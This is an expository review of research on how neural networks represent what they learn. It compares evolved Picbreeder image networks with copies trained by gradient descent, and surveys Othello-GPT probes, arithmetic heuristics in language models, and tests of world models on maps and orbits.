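The main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes one pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as input, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of what the network does on its canvas. Recording a hidden unit's activity at every position likewise gives a picture of what that unit computes. Nobody could make such a record for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

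The best-known example, a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site ran from 2008 until about 2016 and that 9,758 of its published pictures survive with their ancestry. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The site then randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

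The algorithm behind the site, NEAT, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a unit or a connection. It also assigns each unit an activation function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. The visitors had no assigned target. In the skull's lineage, symmetry appeared first, a face-like shape much later, and the skull after that.

To make a copy by gradient descent, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved network as a conventional layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They then kept this architecture, replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network to reproduce the skull's colours at 256 by 256 pixels. After 100,000 training steps, each using every pixel, its image looked the same as the original.

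The two networks' hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry persists from the early layers onward, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 units show a picture that no earlier layer contains. In the copy, the hidden units show irregular patches and fine ripples, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output, after 12 layers of asymmetrical patterns.

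The two networks' pictures are indistinguishable by eye, but their outputs are not exactly identical. Training reduced the copy's error without bringing it to zero, and it did not constrain the colours beyond the edge of the canvas.

### Changing one weight at a time

The researchers varied one weight at a time in each network and watched how the picture changed, to see how the network was organised. They did the same with the Picbreeder networks that draw a butterfly and an apple.

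| Picture | Evolved network | Copy trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens the mouth, another makes an eye wink | The skull distorts in no recognisable way |
| Butterfly | The shape changes but the wings still match | The wings often stop matching |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem around the top of the apple | Changing the apple's size also changes its stem |

The published figures show selected weights, but the researchers also released the results for all of them. They cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found similarly orderly structure to be common among Picbreeder's networks, so the three evolved networks are not rare exceptions.

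One objection is that the copy may be well organised along different lines. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per unit, and a tidy set of features can look untidy if each unit shows a mixture of several. If $h$ is the layer's activity, $W$ the next layer's weights and $T$ any invertible matrix, then

$$Wh = (WT^{-1})(Th),$$

so $Th$ carries the same information as $h$ and is just as good a description of it. Kumar and colleagues tried the description that principal component analysis provides, which picks out the directions along which the activity varies most. The copy then looked slightly more orderly, but far less so than the evolved network. They also changed the weights of each network in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of description. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the copy still fell apart.

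Another possible explanation is the unusual mixture of activation functions. A bell-curve unit applied to $x$ is symmetrical, so these networks can produce symmetry with a single unit. The copy had the same functions available but did not use them this way, and copies built only from ReLU units were also disorderly. There is no comparison with an evolved network made of ReLU units, which would show how much the skull network's tidiness depends on its bell-curve units.

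### What it might cost

The evolved network and its copy draw this skull equally well. Kumar and colleagues expect the difference between the networks' internal representations to matter when a network has to go beyond what it has already learned, and they name three abilities that could suffer.

The first is generalisation where training examples are sparse. Suppose new data show only the right half of a face, with the eye further out. Adjusting $c$ in $f_1$ moves the left eye too, while adjusting $a$ in $f_2$ does not. They think this problem would be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, because little data exists there.

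The second is creativity. Inventing a new face means changing some features of a known one while preserving the regularities that make it a face. Many small changes to the evolved network's weights do this, but almost none do in the copy.

The third is further learning. Training makes small changes to the weights, and if nearly every change breaks a regularity, the network has to keep repairing the damage. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 316*), Kenneth Stanley, one of the four researchers and a co-inventor of NEAT, made the stronger claim that learning should become "increasingly expensive the more you learn".

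The weight changes support these predictions only indirectly, since the researchers did not train the two skull networks on anything new. The advantage also depends on which regularities continue to hold. If the next face has one eye lower than the other, $f_1$ has no number that moves a single eye, while $f_2$ needs only a small adjustment. Built-in symmetry helps when most future pictures will be symmetrical, as most faces are. In other tasks, it may be much less clear which regularities a shared mechanism should capture.

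*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes a general version of the argument. A model trained only to fit observations can have internal parts that do not correspond to separate causes in the world. Two such models may match on everything observed and still respond differently when someone edits one mechanism and leaves the rest alone. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments, but it explains why a low loss cannot show how a model would respond to such an edit. The loss depends only on the outputs of the unedited model.

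### Breeding, wiring or gradient descent?

The two skull networks differ in more than the algorithm that produced them. The evolved network grew from a small one through a long series of pictures that people liked, while the copy received only the finished skull. People tend to like symmetry, so their choices supplied information the copy never had. The evolved network also lacks most of the possible connections, while the copy could use every connection in the layered version.

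Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order in which a network learns features matters most. Once a network has symmetry, later features can build on it. A network that learns the left and right sides separately would have the harder task of merging them later. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave the NEAT algorithm a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, instead of having people choose images along the way. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the algorithm alone does not explain the skull network's tidy structure. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether a different use of gradient descent could produce a similar structure.

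In 2026, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take images and text as input, in place of human visitors. The models' archives were less varied than the human one, and their lineages changed in smaller steps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car, while a comparable model lineage stayed mostly with car parts. Earle and colleagues did not try to reproduce the quality of the networks' representations, so it remains unknown whether human taste is necessary for an orderly representation like the skull network's.

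The role of the wiring is clearer. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many hidden units became symmetrical, though the result was fragile and less orderly than the original. (In the 2025 experiments, gradient descent had got stuck in all three attempts on the skull's original, unlayered wiring.)

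They also tried to find good wiring without starting from Picbreeder. Their method trains a dense network, finds pairs of units in the same layer with very similar pictures, removes one of each pair at random and trains the rest again. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more regular pictures in its hidden units. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so reducing a network's size does not necessarily make it more orderly. For each picture, the results were best at a particular number of layers and quickly got worse with more or fewer.

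Do and colleagues measured order by changing each non-zero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. This is more systematic than judging pictures by eye, but it directly measures how well a network tolerates small changes, not whether it reuses its parts.

Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. It compares the volume of well-organised solutions with the volume of all solutions that fit, and claims that the ratio approaches 1 at the ideal width and depth, so that training has nowhere else to go. For a picture built from $P$ parts by a network of width $W$ and depth $L$, their upper limit on the ratio is

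$$\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}.$$

For seven parts that each combine two inputs, the formulas give an ideal network with a width of 14 and a depth of 3, and an upper limit of about two in a billion. A limit that small contradicts the claim that well-organised solutions are almost the only ones available.

A third group found a way to push gradient descent towards order directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include two authors of the original paper, trained a second network alongside the one that draws the butterfly. The second network compresses each hidden unit's picture into just two numbers and tries to rebuild it. The drawing network minimises

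$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rebuild}},$$

where $L_{\text{rebuild}}$ is the average error of the rebuilt pictures and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A regular picture is easier to rebuild from two numbers than an irregular one, so the penalty favours regular hidden units. To keep the second network from simply adapting to irregular patterns, the researchers trained it only on the quarter of each picture that it already rebuilt best.

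In successful runs, the hidden units captured the butterfly's shape and symmetry much better than those in an ordinary copy. Some random seeds failed, and the network drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. But the result shows that a network can reach a more orderly representation by gradient descent, without human breeders or an evolutionary history.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether order helps with anything besides drawing. On a modular arithmetic task where networks generalise only long after fitting the training data, the best version of the penalty cut the median time to generalise from 98,000 steps to 8,000. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the skulls. However, a second network with fixed random weights also made learning up to about three times faster in some settings, so part of the gain may come from limiting how much the activity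 can vary.

### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Their evidence is mostly requests that a model handles in one context but not in another. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. A 2025 version of ChatGPT could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They infer that these models used separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. GPT-4 did not make the mistake with animals, which they note could mean either that the mechanisms had merged or that the model had learned more cases.

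These examples support the first of the two claims at the start of this section, since the models' outputs were wrong. They do not show a model that answers everything correctly despite a fractured underlying mechanism. They are also ambiguous as evidence of fracture, because GPT-3 would have given similar answers if it had one procedure for adding and a separate difficulty in reading sentences about animals. Settling this requires looking inside the models, where researchers have found large collections of narrow heuristics in some cases.

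More recent evidence is mixed. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports that language models sometimes fail to connect different presentations of the same thing, such as a fact stated in English and in Swahili. In the worst case, they waste capacity and training data by learning parallel representations of it, which is close to what "fractured" means.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports the opposite tendency for artificial sequences produced by several independent processes. A network can represent such processes jointly or separately. For five processes with three states each, a joint representation must track $3^5=243$ combinations of states, while a separate, or factored, representation needs only $5\times(3-1)=10$ dimensions. Transformers learned the factored representation when the processes were independent, so ordinary training can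 find one at least when the data divide cleanly into parts.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the same model may have orderly representations for well-covered topics and fractured ones where data are scarce. As evidence of orderly representations, they cite studies that found smooth geometrical structures inside language models for days of the week, colours and counting. They also warn that a representation that looks untidy may be a good one that people do not yet understand. Nobody has a measure that reliably distinguishes such representations from fractured ones in a large model.

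### The clock and the pizza

People compare the representations in the skull networks largely by looking at pictures, but for modular addition, researchers know exactly how two different mechanisms work. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 9 plus 7 makes 4. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas, 2023) found that small transformers can learn at least two different algorithms for it.

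Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. If the fixed number is $p$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/p$. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, using the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and the matching one for the sine. The answer is the number at the resulting angle. This requires the network to multiply quantities that depend on different inputs, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do.

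The "pizza" algorithm needs no such multiplication. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

The direction of this point is half the sum of the angles, or exactly opposite. On a clock face, these pairs all add up to 4:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
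|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 o'clock | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 7 and 9 | 8 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | none | 0 |

The answer 4 therefore belongs to two opposite slices of the circle, which gives the algorithm its name. To treat opposite slices alike, the network can use absolute values. If $\phi$ is the direction of the midpoint, $|\cos\phi|-|\sin\phi|$ is the same for opposite directions and closely follows $\cos 2\phi$, the cosine of the full sum. ReLU units can compute absolute values easily, because $|u|=\max(u,0)+\max(-u,0)$.

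This method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other, as in the last row of the table, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum is. The experiments used a prime number for $p$, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but some were close to it. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers arranged in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

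Both algorithms can get every sum right, but their raw outputs differ. The pizza algorithm's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while the clock algorithm's does not. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to help tell the networks apart. They also found that small changes in the architecture or the starting weights could lead to a different algorithm, and that some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel.

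This is stronger evidence than the skull example that correct answers do not show how a network computes them. But it does not show that either algorithm is defective, since both use the circular structure of the task rather than a list of memorised sums.

### Are representations converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) argues from other evidence that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as different shadows of the same world.

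They tested this by comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. For example, you can find the ten photographs closest to a given one in a vision model's representation, then do the same with the photographs' captions in a language model. If three of the ten match, the overlap for that photograph is 0.3. More capable vision models overlapped more with each other, and better language models overlapped more with vision models. Vision-language scores remained far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open how much of the gap was noise.

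"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different models' representations converge. A model that must do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and simplicity bias leads different models to the same simple solution.

Later tests support a narrower version of the claim. In 2025, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris translated between the text representations of different models without any matched examples, which would hardly work if those representations had unrelated geometries. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even without real agreement. After correction for this effect, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though agreement about which inputs are close neighbours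 remained.

Kumar and colleagues cite the Platonic paper as an example of the belief that representations improve with scale, but its findings are compatible with theirs. Measures of convergence compare the patterns of activity that inputs produce. In the skull experiments, Kumar and colleagues examined how a network builds those patterns and how they change when a weight changes. Clock and pizza networks both arrange the numbers in circles, so a comparison of their first layers could show close agreement even though their next steps differ. Two models could also converge on the same fractured representation, so agreement between models doesn't show that their representations are good.

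The views do conflict over what to expect from more data and larger models. If the pressures that Huh and colleagues describe are strong enough, separate mechanisms for one concept should eventually merge. Kumar and colleagues accept that this may happen, but think more examples might instead increase fracture while lowering the loss. They suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it starts to represent symmetry only once. In a related experiment by Do and colleagues, one network had to draw three pictures, and the orderly structure disappeared even with their pruning method. However, the network had less to unify, because three different pictures share fewer regularities than several versions of a skull.

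## Do language models learn abstractions or large collections of heuristics?

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It could predict accurately by using abstractions, which are concepts that apply across many situations that differ on the surface, or by using many heuristics, which are narrow rules that each give right answers in limited circumstances. Researchers often ask whether a language model has a world model, an internal model of how part of the world works that can answer questions about new situations. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them.

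Nobody can write down the true world model behind ordinary text, so much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on games, street maps and orbits, where researchers know the rules exactly.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". The network was not given the board, the disc colours or the rules, or told which squares were neighbours.

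After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. But the network might have learned rules that predict legal moves directly from the list of previous moves, without keeping track of the board.

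Li and colleagues looked for the board with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input and learns to predict some fact about the situation, in this case whether a particular square is empty, black or white. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe then does well on new games, the activity must contain that fact in some form. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

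$$p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the list of 512 numbers that make up the activity at one layer, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the softmax function turns the three resulting sums into probabilities.

Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, which was only slightly better than probes of an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer of their own, misclassified as few as 1.7%.

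The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, explains why this did not convince her. The network's activity might be no more than a compressed copy of the move list, and a powerful probe could learn to work out the board from it because the probe, unlike Othello-GPT, was trained on boards. However, nonlinear probes of an untrained network, whose activity also carries information about the moves, got about 26% of squares wrong, which counts against this explanation. Training had therefore made the board much easier to recover, though this alone does not show that the network used it.

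To test whether the network used this representation, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity partway through its computation until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. If the network used the representation, it should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Measured against the altered board, the change reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have memorised, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

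### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work after all if they predict whose disc is on a square instead of the disc's colour.

| Probe | Squares classified correctly at a late layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 74.4% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.3% |
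| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.5% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's. If $+1$ stands for black and $-1$ for white, the disc's colour is

$$c = m\,t.$$

This is the exclusive-or function again, apart from a change of sign. No linear probe can compute it from $m$ and $t$, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

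The linear result largely answers the objection about powerful probes, because a linear probe is too weak to work out a board from a list of moves. It also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction at each layer, instead of adjusting the activity in many small steps. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Mitchell writes that the study made her rethink her position, especially after she and some collaborators tried to disprove its claims and failed.

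However, the board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the complete board first appeared. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. But altering the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network seems to use several methods at once.

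Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven larger or differently built language models. Trained on all the random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The models' internal representations were also similar enough that a linear transformation could align one model's with another's. Error rates rose to roughly 3% to 6% when the models had to produce two moves at once.

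### How the network works out the board

A person following a game of Othello would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a model making one update per layer would need as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot track the board in the same way.

In 2024 a group of student researchers examined how the network works, and Mitchell describes how their findings complicated the story for her. They found neurons that act as rules about small parts of the board. One responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already have discs, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often, but not always, right, since one of those discs may belong to the other player. Other neurons then have to correct the mistake.

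The rule also applies only to those squares. The network uses other neurons for the same pattern one line over, although the rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board. This resembles the fractured representations from the previous section. The students' best guess was that the network combines many such rules, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a more compact algorithm.

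Their report is consistent with the probe studies, which show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The students investigated how the network computes the representation, which can be accurate and useful even if the network has no concise procedure for computing it.

### Arithmetic with overlapping rules

Othello-GPT has only one task, but researchers have found similar rules in general-purpose language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". Their main example was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. It reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it does not receive the separate digits that the method taught in school requires.

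They first used activation patching to locate the parts of the model that matter. This technique runs the model on one prompt but replaces a single component's activity with activity recorded on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes the first prompt's answer, 158, less likely and the second's, 38, more likely, the component plays a part in the calculation. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four basic operations.

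Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Overlapping rules can together pick out the answer, even though no single neuron does. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. The only number raised by all three is 158.

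Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, although a match required only about 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron and those the rule covers. The researchers found stronger evidence by switching neurons off. When they switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, generally more than on other prompts. Switching off the neurons whose rules matched a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

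When the model answered a prompt incorrectly, its heuristic neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than they did on prompts it got right, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they raised the correct answer's score too little. The mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics, since the prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than the prompts it got right.

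The researchers also examined versions of another model, Pythia, saved at different stages of training. Heuristics already explained most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage when it could do arithmetic well, and they developed gradually from there. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method. The study leaves open whether models that read numbers digit by digit learn something closer to the school method.

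### A map of Manhattan

The studies of Othello and arithmetic looked inside networks. Researchers can also test for a world model using only a network's outputs, but checking one prediction at a time is not enough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. A player may drop a disc into any of the seven columns that still has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping any record of the game.

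Their own tests therefore use longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations and a continuation is possible after only one sequence, the model should accept it after that sequence and reject it after the other.

The main experiment used taxi journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Transformers were trained on lists that gave a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". One set of lists contained shortest routes, another shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third random wandering. On new pairs of places, the transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe also correctly identified the intersection the transformer had reached in 91% of cases.

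The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per step | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
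| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Each step of a route in the test had a 1% chance of a detour, although Quanta Magazine describes the test as blocking 1% of the streets. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so roughly a third of routes that long would meet at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

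Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each transformer's directions. Even the map from the transformer trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one.

The test of matching continuations is very strict. A pair of routes fails if, in any of 30 sampled continuations, the transformer gives some turn a probability of at least 1% after one route but not after the other. This may be why the transformer trained on random wandering failed the test half the time but still handled detours almost perfectly. Its training data were also full of aimless turns, so detours were nothing new, whereas they were out of distribution for a transformer trained on shortest routes.

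Othello shows the same pattern. Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% on matching continuations, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. A version trained on tournament games scored 0%, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced. The students found their many local rules in the network trained on random games, so a collection of heuristics can be very reliable when the training data cover the situations where it is used.

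Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets in only 21% of cases.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A world model should also help with new tasks about the same world. Kepler used the shapes of planets' orbits to predict their positions, but Newton's laws also explained the forces that produce those orbits and applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had likewise gone beyond predicting them to learning Newton's laws.

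They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

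The network predicted forces poorly even for our own solar system. For larger samples of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. When a simple learner received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

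A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned that mass from the planet's path. The researchers therefore included two force measurements from every test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still failed to recover the law.

In a related test, Vafa and colleagues assigned random labels to Othello boards, trained a network further on 100 labelled move sequences, and checked whether it gave the same answer to different sequences that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of an untrained one. Networks that had learned the game seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers trained another type of network that had learned the game to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong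 but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

This is compatible with the accurate linear probes. A network may represent every disc in its activity and still rely on some other feature when it learns a new task from only 100 examples, just as image classifiers often ignore a feature they could use.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit transformer failed partly because of how its data was tokenized. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered the arrangement of these positions only roughly, with a circular orbit coming out as four fuzzy clusters.

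They trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding a little noise so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force.

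Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,r_t}{|r_t|^3},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network that receives only the last two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse reliably, but it has everything it needs for this calculation.

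The experiment shows how strongly inductive bias can determine which abstraction a network learns. It only partly answers the earlier study, because it used a single planet and a sun of fixed mass and did not test whether the network could apply the force to a new task. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted future positions more accurately. Its rule is a genuine abstraction that covers every orbit in the data, but it would not predict what happens when a second large body comes near.

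### From a look-up table to a simulator

Whether a network has a world model therefore depends on what a world model should be able to do. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell uses the solar system to illustrate a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, which ranks world models by the questions they can help answer.

| Kind of model | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
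|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question with a stored answer | Anything else |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will the planets be tomorrow? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets | Where will the planets be tomorrow? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
| Simulator that includes gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Questions about anything it leaves out |

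The first orbit transformer resembles an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, because it predicted positions very well but gave meaningless forces. Mitchell compared the way language models arrange related words to a map. She likened their ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knew of little evidence that language models contained anything like a detailed causal simulator.

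By her definition, a world model should be causal, abstract and easy to use. She accepts that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is causal, because changing it changes the predicted moves. But if the network computes the board with many local rules, she thinks it is closer to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles. Such a model can be accurate without being abstract or adaptable. She doubts that Othello-GPT could easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

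That example is a slightly unfair test, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares and could not play on them even if its internal rules were general. A fairer test would measure how much additional training the network needs to play on them. The later experiment with random labels on boards was closer to this, and its result supports her doubts.

Mitchell concluded that there was not yet strong evidence that large language models have abstract world models. She suspects that people form abstractions partly because their limited memory and energy prevent them from learning enormous numbers of specific rules. If so, giving a network more capacity might reduce the pressure to find general rules. Her essay does not test this idea. Her work on abstraction puzzles, which the next section covers, provides more direct evidence about what language models can do.

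### The case that prediction leads to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known argument that language models learn abstractions. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model trained to predict text can do more than imitate its writers. To predict the next word well enough, he argued, a model must learn about the causes of the text, including the facts it describes and the writer's thoughts. It could then work out what an unusually wise person would say, even if no such person wrote any of its training data.

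A theorem by Vafa and colleagues supports part of this argument. It shows that, in any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model that always identifies exactly which tokens can come next has also recovered every possible sequence. But their Connect Four example shows that almost perfect prediction may not be enough to do this, and real models are never perfect. Sutskever himself later said in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

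Studies of larger networks have also found computation that goes beyond isolated rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In some positions, its network represented the best moves for later turns and depended on those representations to choose its current move. This is evidence of planning ahead, although Leela learned to win at chess rather than to predict text.

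*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-step computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, patterns of activity associated with Texas appeared first and helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the same patterns for "small" and "opposite" were active whether the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

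Their study of addition makes the contrast between abstractions and heuristics less sharp. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of patterns to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. These patterns resemble the range and last-digit rules in Llama 3. But the model also used some of them in other contexts, such as working out the year in a journal citation, so it had not learned a separate rule for every kind of text.

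Enough heuristics may amount to a general procedure if they combine in the right way. Column addition, for example, uses a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Each entry in the table is as narrow as any neuron's rule in Llama 3, but the method is general because a person can apply the same rules to every column, however long the numbers are. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step indefinitely before it produces a token, but a model that writes out its working can reuse the same rules at every step.

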